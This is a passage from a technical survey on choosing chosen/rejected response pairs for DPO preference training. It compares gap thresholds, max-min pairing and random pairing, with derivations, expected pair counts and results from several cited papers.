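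The two rules give the same pairs when a programmatic check marks each response only as a pass or a failure, because the only possible gap is between a pass and a failure. With eight responses per prompt, four passes give 16 pairs and one pass gives 7, so the prompts that the model solves about half the time supply the most pairs.

With finer scores, using two cutoffs and discarding the responses that score between them removes the near-ties that a single cutoff lets through. In the earlier example pool (9.1, 7.8, 7.2, 6.5, 6.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 2.0), taking chosen responses that score at least 7 and rejected ones that score at most 5.5 keeps nine pairs, and the smallest gap is 1.8 instead of 0.7.

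*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses such a band to train a model that writes search queries. Each post has 16 candidate queries, scored from 0 to 1 by how well the retrieved material helps a second model, the predictor. With one predictor, chosen queries must score at least 0.65 and rejected ones at most 0.55. The limits are 0.75 and 0.65 with a second predictor, and 0.55 and 0.45 with a third. They differ because each predictor produces a different distribution of scores. The pipeline also requires a gap of at least 0.10, which the band already guarantees, and caps the number of pairs at 8 or 10 per post.

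A threshold can also label responses that have no partner. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) treats a lone response as winning if its reward exceeds the threshold and as losing otherwise. A theorem in the paper places a suitable threshold between the average rewards of losing and winning responses, with a margin on each side, so the two averages must be far enough apart to fit both margins. This is harder to achieve across prompts than within one, because a bad answer to an easy question may outscore the best answer to a hard one.

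### The RS-DPO algorithm

An early statement of the gap threshold comes from Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*. For each prompt they sampled k responses from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and went through every ordered pair. Response i enters the dataset as chosen, with response j as rejected, if

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\Big) > \eta$$

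where r_i and r_j are the two scores, τ is a temperature and η is the threshold. Since σ is an increasing function, the condition is equivalent to

$$r_i - r_j > \delta, \qquad \delta = \tau \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The sigmoid therefore changes only the units. The three thresholds they tried, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, correspond to score gaps of 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20 when τ = 1. If the reward model's scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, η is the minimum probability with which the chosen response should win.

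They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using 16 responses per prompt. The table gives their results with 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The win rate comes from 300 questions in the original AlpacaEval. It is not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 figures above, because the original AlpacaEval compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model and does not correct for length.

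| Pairing | Pairs | MT-Bench | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before DPO) | – | 5.12 | 60.20 |
| The dataset's original comparisons | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.33 |
| Highest against a random other response | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.00 |
| Highest against lowest | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.48 |
| Gap threshold, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.75 |
| Gap threshold, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.17 |
| Gap threshold, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.67 |

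The gap threshold has the best figures in both columns, but its lead over max-min pairing is small. The win rates have standard errors of about 2.5 points, and only the loosest threshold is more than 2 points ahead. That threshold also supplied six times as many pairs and, since Khaki and colleagues trained for four passes over each dataset, six times as many updates.

They controlled for size by drawing 10,300 pairs at random from those that passed the strictest threshold. The MT-Bench score was 5.37, against 5.34 for max-min pairing. They concluded that their method is still better at equal size, but a difference of 0.03 on a ten-point scale is not evidence that either method is better.

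Their temperature test suggests how much win rates can differ by chance. Lowering τ to 0.8 with η = 0.85 produces a minimum gap of 1.39, the same as η = 0.80 with τ = 1. The two datasets contain 63,796 and 63,938 pairs and must be almost identical, yet the trained models' win rates were 77.33% and 79.67%. The two stricter thresholds in the table beat max-min pairing by less than this 2.34-point difference.

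A second set of runs used 12,193 prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, and compared two reward models with the same architecture. One was trained on a broad mixture of preference data and the other on WebGPT alone. At η = 0.90, the broad model's scores yielded 12,611 pairs and the narrow model's only 3,449, because its scores were closer together. Lowering η to 0.85 gave the narrow model a similar number, 11,458. The model trained on these pairs scored 5.24 on MT-Bench, the same as with max-min pairs from the same reward model, but its win rate was 3 points higher.

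Later pipelines often drop the sigmoid and set δ directly on the scorer's scale. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, chose a minimum gap of 2.0 after testing several values. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, to exclude noisy pairs while leaving enough training data. Their score averages GPT-4o's rating of the teaching with the predicted chance that the student will answer the next question correctly. Each tutoring turn had four candidate remarks, one from a human tutor and three from language models, which allowed at most six pairs. From 3,080 turns they obtained 9,662 training pairs, about half the maximum.

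### How many pairs to expect

A developer can estimate the yield of a gap threshold before sampling anything. Suppose the scores for one prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between two of them is then normal with mean zero and standard deviation s√2. It exceeds δ in one direction or the other with probability 2Q(δ/(s√2)), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Multiplying by the number of possible pairs gives

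$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pairs}] = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot 2\,Q\Big(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\Big)$$

| Responses in the pool | δ = 1 standard deviation | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 18.9 | 4.1 |

At a fixed threshold, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses per prompt. With eight responses per prompt, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about as many pairs as max-min pairing, but from fewer prompts, because some prompts supply several pairs and many supply none.

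A single threshold also selects many more pairs from prompts with widely spread scores. With δ = 2 points and eight responses per prompt, the formula gives an average of 13.4 pairs for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 4.4 for a standard deviation of 1, and 0.13 for a standard deviation of 0.5. If a dataset contains equal numbers of these three kinds of prompt, the first kind provides three quarters of the pairs.

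The counts in RS-DPO suggest that this happens in practice. The loosest threshold kept 5.2% of all pairs, from 10,300 prompts with 120 pairs each. If every prompt's scores were normally distributed with the same spread, that share would imply a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the strictest threshold would have kept about 2,500 pairs, but it kept 12,795. A minority of prompts with much wider scores would explain the excess, although heavy tails within each pool could also produce it.

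Max-min pairing gives equal weight to every prompt it keeps, while threshold pairing favours prompts with widely spread scores. That may be desirable, since a model learns little from a prompt with eight equally good answers. But the spread may also come from inconsistent scoring, and a few open-ended prompts can dominate the dataset.

### Repeated and middle-ranked responses

With a threshold, some responses also appear in many pairs. The next table shows how often each response in the example pool is chosen and how often it is rejected.

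| Score | Max-min | Gap threshold of 2 | Score cut at 7 | All 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| 7.8 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 1 |
| 7.2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 2 |
| 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| 6.1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 5 |
| 4.9 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 6 |
| 2.0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 7 |

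Under the gap threshold, four middle responses are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. This never happens with a score cut, because each response is either above or below it.

At the start of training, when every pair has weight one half, these counts determine the combined gradient. If c_i is the number of pairs in which response i is chosen and d_i the number in which it is rejected, the gradients for one prompt add up to

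$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - d_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Under the gap threshold, the responses scoring 6.5 and 6.1 each have a net weight of zero, so they are not directly pushed up or down. The 9.1 response gets a weight of +5 and the 2.0 response a weight of −7. The cut gives every response on the same side the same weight, with +5 for each of the top three and −3 for each of the other five. These weights apply to the first step and change once the model begins to separate the pairs.

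If the 2.0 response is degenerate text, half of the gap-threshold pairs from this prompt mainly train the model to avoid gibberish, so a gap threshold shares the suspected weakness of max-min pairing in large pools. The 2.0 response also appears seven times in a single pass over the data, and such repetition can affect the result, as in the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

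In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) object to pairs that leave out the best response. K candidates form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and only K − 1 of them, or 2/K of the total, contain the best response. That share is 25% with eight candidates and 12.5% with 16. The other pairs only teach the model how to order inferior responses. A middling response is pushed down when paired with the best one and up when paired with a bad one, which Mohsin and colleagues describe as conflicting supervision.

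A model can satisfy both comparisons by ranking the three responses in order, so "conflicting" is too strong. The drawback is that some of the training goes towards distinctions that may not matter. A threshold also removes close pairs, which raises the share of pairs that include the best response above 2/K. In the example pool, the best response appears in 5 of the 14 gap-threshold pairs, or 36%.

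The experiments give the argument limited support. Mohsin and colleagues prompted models to solve 450 mathematics problems with eight different strategies, and a judge model scored each solution from 0 to 1. The first training phase paired the best solution with each of the other seven. The models became much better at selecting a suitable strategy, but their average accuracy on the three benchmarks that supplied the training problems rose by only 0.2 to 0.9 points. A second phase, which trained the models to carry out a strategy well, added another 5.0 to 5.7 points. About 43% of the pairs in this second phase had score gaps below 0.15. Mohsin and colleagues deliberately included these pairs to teach fine distinctions, and a gap threshold would have removed them.

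The RS-DPO results also indicate that including the highest-scoring response does not make up for a poor choice of rejected response. Khaki and colleagues found that pairing the highest-scoring response with a random other one did worse than both max-min pairing and the gap threshold. They suggest that a random rejected response is sometimes nearly as good as the chosen one.

### Rules that combine conditions

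Many recent pipelines put conditions on both the score gap and the quality of the chosen response. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) required a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2. This excluded a prompt with a best score of 6 and a worst score of 1, because the best score was too low, and a prompt with scores of 10 and 9, because the gap was too small.

Such conditions can change the composition of a dataset. Liu and colleagues generated responses at three levels of reasoning effort. For the smaller model, their Japanese mathematics problems yielded 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high, while an English mathematics source yielded 5,000, 5,000 and 874. If the team began with similar numbers of prompts at each level, the most likely reason for the drop is that more reasoning makes all four answers to a prompt correct more often, which leaves too small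 a gap between their scores. The limits on length may also have removed some of the longest responses.

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) uses a simpler combination of filters to train models that reframe how people explain events in their lives. It keeps the highest-versus-lowest pair if the scores differ by at least 0.5, and removes near-duplicates, meaning texts with more than 95% overlap on a standard measure. A minimum score gap can miss near-duplicates because a scorer may give quite different scores to two almost identical texts.

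The required gap can also depend on the quality of the responses. In *DharmaOCR*, the gap must be at least 200 points if either response scores 900 or more. *DharmaOCR* also keeps pairs of weaker responses, arguing that a large gap still helps the model recognise undesirable patterns, even if the chosen response is imperfect.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits repetition. After applying a minimum gap, it keeps the four pairs with the largest gaps for each instruction and lets no response appear more than twice. In the example pool, the four largest gaps all involve the 2.0 response, so applying the limit after choosing those four pairs would leave only two. Enforcing the limit during selection gives four pairs, with 9.1 and 7.8 each chosen against both 4.9 and 2.0.

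### Per-prompt thresholds and random acceptance

A developer can offset differences in spread by setting δ as a multiple of each pool's standard deviation, the unit Xiao and colleagues used to define their positions. With δ at two standard deviations, a prompt with eight roughly normal scores supplies about 4.4 pairs on average. But eight nearly identical responses then supply as many pairs as eight very different ones, even though the score gaps between the similar ones may be mostly scorer error. A global threshold drops prompts whose scores are that close. Combining a small global minimum gap with a cap on pairs per prompt excludes the smallest differences and keeps prompts with widely spread scores from supplying too many pairs.

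RS-DPO, despite the "rejection sampling" in its full name, accepts or rejects each pair by a fixed rule. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, made the decision random. They accept a pair with probability

$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{\text{rs}}}\Big)$$

where Δ is the pair's score gap, Δ_max is the largest gap in that prompt's pool, and β_rs controls how selective the rule is. It is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss. Ge and colleagues write Δ as a signed difference, which depends on the order of the two responses, but the rule makes sense as a filter on gaps only if Δ is the absolute difference.

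The pair with the largest gap always passes. As β_rs approaches zero, only that pair passes and the rule becomes max-min pairing, while a very large β_rs keeps every pair. In the example pool with β_rs = 2, a pair with a gap of 5.8 passes with probability 0.52, and a pair with a gap of 2 passes with probability 0.08.

The rule compares each gap with the largest in the same pool, so it can keep most pairs even when all the scores are close. If the largest gap in a pool is 0.3, every pair passes with probability at least 0.86 at the same β_rs, whereas a global gap threshold of 2 would keep none.

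This property suits the task Ge and colleagues studied, in which a shopping assistant must call the right software tool and skip written reasoning on easy requests. A response earns 1 point if correct, minus a small penalty for each sentence of reasoning, which is larger on prompts the model usually solves. When all six sampled responses are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and many of these close pairs pass and train the model to be brief. When some are wrong, Δ_max is about 1. With β_rs = 0.1, a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 because of length then passes about once in 8,000 times, so nearly all the surviving pairs compare a correct response with a wrong one.

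Stricter acceptance gave higher accuracy in their tests. With β_rs = 1, they kept 79% of about 120,000 pairs, and the model made the right tool call 84.1% of the time. At 0.1 they kept 43% and accuracy was 89.2%, and near zero they kept 10% and accuracy was 90.0%. Six responses form 15 pairs, so strict max-min pairing would keep under 7%. Ties for the largest gap probably account for the rest of the 10%. The model wrote unnecessary reasoning least often at 0.1, for 6% of requests, compared with 13% near zero. These results depend on an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Without it, accuracy at β_rs = 0.1 was 63.8%.

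A comparison from outside language modelling favours a fixed threshold, though only on one measure. *Learning to Rank Propagators in Constraint Programming* (2026) trains a model to order the steps of a constraint solver, using pairs in which one ordering ran faster than the other. The model solved the most test problems, 654 of 698, when trained on pairs whose relative difference in running time passed a fixed threshold. It solved fewer with a random rule that favoured larger differences, and fewer with a rule that paired only the K fastest orderings with the K slowest. That last rule, a broader form of max-min pairing, gave slightly lower total and median running times.

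## Random pairing and the coverage of comparisons

Highest-versus-lowest and threshold pairing use the scores both to select pairs and to label them. Random pairing selects pairs partly or wholly at random and uses the scores mainly for labelling. Its score gaps are narrower, but its comparisons can cover more of the quality range.

### Three forms of random pairing

In the simplest form of random pairing, a developer draws two responses from the whole pool. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the expected gap between the two scores is 1.13s whatever the pool size. Two random members of a large pool are equivalent to two fresh samples, so the developer might as well sample only two responses per prompt.

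The developer can instead draw one response from each side of a score cut. If the cut lies c standard deviations above the mean, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score gap}] = \frac{\varphi(c)}{Q(c)\,[1-Q(c)]}\; s$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Q(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds c. This gives 1.60s for a cut at the mean and 1.81s for a cut one standard deviation above it. The pool size affects only the chance that a prompt has responses on both sides.

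The remaining form pairs the highest-scoring response with a random other one, as Khaki and colleagues did in one of their runs. The highest of n scores lies on average d₂(n)/2 standard deviations above the mean. The other n − 1 scores must balance it, so they lie slightly below the mean on average, and the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score gap}] = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{d_2(n)}{2}\; s$$

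The expected gap between the best response and a random one of the others is 1.45s with five responses, compared with 2.33s for max-min pairing. With 200 responses it is 2.76s, about half the max-min gap. In the example pool of eight, the seven responses below the best one average 5.7, so the expected gap is 3.4 points. The expected gap for a plain random pair is 2.5 points, and the gap for the max-min pair is 7.1.

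### What each rule compares

The average gap is a poor measure of coverage. The next table splits a model's possible responses to a prompt into a better and a worse half at the median score. It shows how often each rule compares responses from these halves when each pool has five responses.

| Rule | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Both from the better half | One from each half | Both from the worse half |
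|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 1.13 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One from each side of the median | 1.60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Highest against a random other | 1.45 | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Max-min | 2.33 | 3% | 94% | 3% |

Max-min pairing almost always compares a good response with a bad one. Pairing the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random compares two good responses more often than plain random pairing does, and almost never compares two bad ones. This best-versus-random pairing did worse than max-min pairing in experiments by both Khaki and colleagues and Pace and colleagues, although its comparisons seem useful for a model that already answers well.

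Plain random pairing also needs fewer responses per pair. Sixteen responses to one prompt give one max-min pair, but sixteen responses spread over eight prompts give eight random pairs. Because random pairing doesn't select the extremes of a large pool, it avoids whatever makes max-min pairing perform worse as the pool grows. However, it produces many near-ties, which make it more vulnerable to a weak scorer. If scores are normally distributed, 28% of random pairs have a gap below half a standard deviation.

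### The reward that best-of-n pairs teach

Pairing the best of n responses with another response implicitly defines a reward function, which training on the pairs pushes a model to match. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar derive this function for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They do not train or test DPO policies, although the DPO loss has the same form.

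The derivation rests on a theorem from an earlier paper by the same three authors, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). Suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution p₊ and rejected ones, independently, from a distribution p₋. The preferences in the data then fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

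A response has a high reward if it appears as chosen much more often than as rejected. To apply this to best-of-n data, let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y, so that F is 0.9 for a response at the 90th percentile. When every single response is rare, as with long texts, the best of n responses has a probability of about nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times the model's own probability for y. If the rejected response is an independent random sample, the reward is therefore

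$$r(x,y) \approx (n-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

and if it is the worst of another n samples, the reward is

$$r(x,y) \approx (n-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Both functions rank responses correctly when the scorer does. The difference between two responses' rewards, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, grows linearly with n. Because these rewards are learned from the data, the margin corresponds to DPO's implicit margin, not the score gap.

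With n = 5 and a random rejected response, the reward margin is 6.4 between responses at the 50th and 10th percentiles, 2.4 between the 90th and 50th, and only 0.4 between the 99th and 90th. With the worst of five as the rejected response, the same three margins are 8.8, 8.8 and 9.6. Training with random rejected responses therefore produces a reward that separates poor responses from average ones but barely distinguishes good from excellent. This may partly explain why max-min pairs did better in the experiments that compared the two.

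The formula also implies that DPO with β = 1 would reproduce the distribution of the best of n responses, provided that the reference model had produced the samples and a fully flexible model matched the reward for random rejected responses exactly. A smaller β would favour high-reward responses more strongly. With β = 0.1 and n = 5, the model's probability for a response would be proportional to its reference probability times F⁴⁰, which is the distribution of the best of 41.

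Real pipelines draw both responses from one pool, so the two are not independent. An independent random response beats the best of n others with probability 1/(n + 1), and these reversals keep the target reward finite. In a single pool, the chosen response always scores higher, so the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Pukdee and colleagues show that pairing the best response with a random other one then gives the same objective as pairing it with the worst, except for how often each comparison appears. If the model's rewards are bounded, the learned margins approach those of the independent case as n grows. The difference shrinks as 1/(n − 1) when the rejected response is random and exponentially when it is the worst. The approximation is therefore least reliable at n = 2, which is plain random pairing.

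### Margin against connectivity

Wide margins make a reward easier to learn, because a model can misestimate both responses somewhat and still rank them correctly. But increasing the number of responses, n, also concentrates the comparisons on the extremes of the quality range. With random pairing, 12.5% of pairs compare a response from the top quarter of the range with one from the bottom quarter. With max-min pairing, the share is 56% for five responses and 98% for sixteen.

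Pukdee and colleagues measure what this concentration costs with a quantity called connectivity. For two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, let Δf and Δg be the margins they assign to the same pair. Connectivity is then

$$\kappa = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

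If κ is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, so we cannot tell from the training data which is right.

Suppose a prompt has a short list of possible responses, from which n are sampled. As n grows, a best-against-worst dataset consists almost entirely of comparisons between the best and worst responses on the list, and the share of other pairs shrinks exponentially. Two reward functions that differ only in how they rate a middling response then disagree on almost no training pairs, so connectivity also shrinks exponentially. If the rejected response is chosen at random, the comparisons form a star with the best response at the centre. Connectivity then levels off above zero, because comparing every response with the best one is enough to rank them all.

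Both effects appear in a lower bound on the share of test pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly, which Pukdee and colleagues prove for independent random rejected responses:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\Big(\Big|\log\tfrac{F(y)}{F(y')}\Big| \ge k+\tfrac{M}{n}\Big) - \frac{D\,C}{n^2k^2\kappa}\right]$$

Here y and y′ are the two responses of a test pair, M and D are constants, and C shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. A larger n helps through n² but hurts through κ. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when labels are easy to get and generating responses takes most of the resources. A developer with an automatic scorer is normally in the second situation.

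The bound only partly supports this advice. More training pairs shrink C, and with it the whole error term, so the choice of n matters less when data is plentiful. But more pairs do not change which n makes that term smallest, so the bound does not imply that a small n will perform best.

### Two tests on reward models

In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues generated 16 random vectors, which served as both prompts and responses, and used a small neural network to define the true reward. They then trained a network of the same design on pairs made of the best of n responses and an independent random response. With few pairs, a larger n gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, n = 2 was at least as accurate as every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than n = 8. Pairing the best response with an independent worst response produced the same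 pattern.

These conditions favour coverage. Sixteen prompts with 16 responses each allow only 1,920 different comparisons, so 8,192 pairs include each one about four times on average, and 131,072 pairs about 68 times. No dataset of language model responses comes close to covering its possible comparisons this fully. The test also gave equal weight to every comparison, including those between two poor responses. Because the rejected response was independent, about a third of the pairs at n = 2 had the better response marked as rejected. This helps the model learn the size of each margin, which pairs labelled by a scorer don't show.

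The second experiment used UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as a proxy for true quality. Here both responses came from the same pool, so n = 2 was equivalent to random pairing. Larger pools again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs n = 2 matched them and never did better. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random other response when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many. The pattern was broadly the same for responses from three other models, though results varied more between runs when there were few pairs.

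Random pairing still needed fewer responses to reach a given accuracy. The reward model was as accurate with 8,192 random pairs, which required 16,384 responses, as with 2,048 pairs from pools of sixteen, which required 32,768.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the small n did not perform best because the test pairs did not cover all comparisons evenly. The reward model may also have contributed. It was a frozen language model with a single trainable linear layer on top, so it had little freedom to rate middling responses independently of good and bad ones. It could learn from the extremes and infer ratings for the rest. A fully trainable model might need comparisons of middling responses more.

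Coverage also depends on which responses enter the pool. In a further experiment with 512 pairs and n = 4, Pukdee and colleagues made responses from a chosen band of scores more or less common before pairing. Their theory predicts that the margin between two responses widens when more of the pool lies between them in quality. On safety prompts, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On UltraFeedback, adding medium-to-high-scoring responses lowered accuracy, and removing some raised it. On grade-school mathematics, removing medium-scoring responses helped, which is less obvious. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the model, whose typical responses already scored as well as the chosen ones in the test.

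These results concern ranking accuracy, but a DPO model needs to produce good responses, which it may do without knowing which of two poor ones is worse. A quarter of plain random pairs compare two responses from the worse half. These pairs improve a reward model's ranking but probably help a policy less. Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on policy training as an open question.

### How often each comparison appears

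Pair frequency can nevertheless change what DPO learns, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the true rewards. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus an average of the model's errors on each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears. The error is how far the model's preference probability is from the one in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves the same for DPO. If the model cannot fit every pair, it fits the frequent ones more closely, even when this worsens its fit to the rest.

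The paper's three-response example shows how this happens. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely.

With β = 1, the implicit margin is 2θ for A over B, θ for A over C, and −θ for B over C. The comparisons of B with A and of B with C call for a negative θ, because B is the best response. The comparison of A with C calls for a positive one. If k_AB, k_AC and k_BC count the comparisons, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

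$$2k_{AB}\big[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2\theta)\big] + k_{AC}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(\theta)\big] + k_{BC}\big[\sigma(-2)-\sigma(\theta)\big] = 0$$

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | θ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

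In the unbalanced dataset, 50 of the 60 comparisons are between A and C, and A wins about 73% of those. The model therefore raises the probability of A, which it can do only by lowering that of B. Although every label distribution is correct, B, the best response, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value.

Balanced pairs are not always better. Suppose the dataset compared only B with C, as max-min pairing would with all three responses in the pool. The equation then gives θ = −2 and an average reward of 1.75, well above the balanced result. The model ranks A below C, but it produces B 87% of the time. Concentrating on one comparison did harm in the first dataset because that comparison pulled θ away from the best response.

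A sufficiently flexible model avoids the conflict. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the optimum for some objectives does not depend on how the developer samples the pairs. Labels from a scorer do not meet this condition, because the higher-scoring response always wins.

Chen and colleagues mainly study Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that trains towards a finite margin. At its optimum, the model raises the probability of each response according to that response's average chance of beating the responses in the sample. Suppose two good responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 4 and 3. They beat a response with reward 0 almost equally often, 98% and 95% of the time, but they beat a response with reward 3.5 62% and 38% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain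 conditions on the preferences, sampling better responses more often widens the learned differences between good responses. Sampling this way also makes the model's output less diverse. A developer who wants to separate good responses from excellent ones therefore has a reason to include some strong rejected responses, which random pairing does and max-min pairing rarely does.

### A mild preference for wide gaps

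A developer can use sampling schemes other than uniform random pairing and pairing the two extremes. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how fast DPO converges when each response has its own parameter, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, with uniform random pairs and exact gradients, the error in every implicit margin is at most 0.588 raised to the number of training steps, so after ten steps it is at most 0.005.

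They then mix uniform pairs with pairs in which one response comes from a distribution weighted by exp(r) and the other from one weighted by exp(−r). Convergence becomes quadratic, which means that once the error is small, each step roughly squares it. The reason is visible in the total weight that the mixture gives to two responses whose rewards differ by d, counting both how often it draws them and the size of the training step:

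$$w(d) = 2 + e^{d} + e^{-d} = \frac{1}{\sigma(d)\,[1-\sigma(d)]}$$

The denominator is the slope of the logistic function at d. This slope falls as the gap widens, so an error of a given size produces a weaker gradient on a wide-gap pair. The mixture gives such pairs more weight, which exactly offsets the weaker gradient.

The correction is small. The weight is 4 for two equally good responses and 5.09, or 27% more, for two responses with the largest possible difference, 1. Max-min pairing favours wide gaps far more heavily than this. However, the result concerns the speed of training under ideal conditions, and does not account for errors in the scores or for which responses the developer most wants the model to learn from.

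True rewards are unavailable in practice, so the version Shi and colleagues tested on language models uses the difference between the current model and the reference to adjust how responses are generated. It improved on ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a safety dataset and by 5.4% on a second set of prompts.

### Choosing pairs before they have labels

Much of the research on selecting pairs deals with human labelling, where the label is unknown until after the pair is chosen and the aim is to spend a limited budget on the most informative comparisons. A developer with a scored pool already has a label for every pair and can use the scores to choose among them. A second person may disagree with the first, but rescoring a pair usually adds nothing.

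*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* treats the problem with human labels as one of experimental design. A design D is a probability distribution over the available pairs. For each pair, let g be the gradient of the implicit margin with respect to the model's parameters, and let Σ_D be the average of ggᵀ under the design. For a large enough number of labels m, the shortfall of the trained policy from the best possible one satisfies, with high probability,

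$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{K}{m}\,\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

J is the expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, K is a constant, and Σ_D† is the generalised inverse of Σ_D. The Fisher information matrix I measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the model's output. The trace is large when the design barely tests a direction that strongly affects the output. A matching lower bound contains the same trace, so a poor design limits the performance of every estimation method.

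This is another way to measure coverage, and it does not depend on score gaps. Comparing two equally good responses can provide a lot of information if their content differs, but comparing near-identical responses provides almost none because their gradients are nearly equal. The ideal design depends on the best policy's parameters, which are not known in advance, but the paper proves that using the reference model's parameters works nearly as well if they are close to the best policy's.

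In synthetic tests, the design based on the reference model beat uniform sampling of pairs, especially with few labels. Sampling responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model did worst. Ordinary random pairing is closer to this method than to uniform sampling, because a developer's pool contains the responses the model is most likely to produce. If the model's responses vary little, two chosen at random may therefore cover much less than one would expect from random pairing.

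The gains extended to small language models. In one experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews from 175 labelled pairs. Selecting each pair from eight candidate responses gave a better balance of reward and drift from the reference model than comparing two arbitrary responses. In another experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs that the method selected from the 160,800 in Anthropic's dialogue dataset. At all three sampling temperatures, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

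*Random Is Hard to Beat* reaches a less favourable conclusion about active selection in online DPO, where the current model generates fresh candidates throughout training and a judge labels only the pairs that a selection rule picks. The paper compares random pairs with a two-stage active method that first selects the prompts on which the model's output is most uncertain, then keeps the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The second stage resembles choosing pairs with wide reward gaps, with the model scoring its own responses.

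The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges. Active selection did not consistently raise the win rate. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was not statistically significant when a strong reward model was the judge, and active selection did worse when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. The paper attributes these results to the model's own responses, which it considers informative enough for random pairs to work well.

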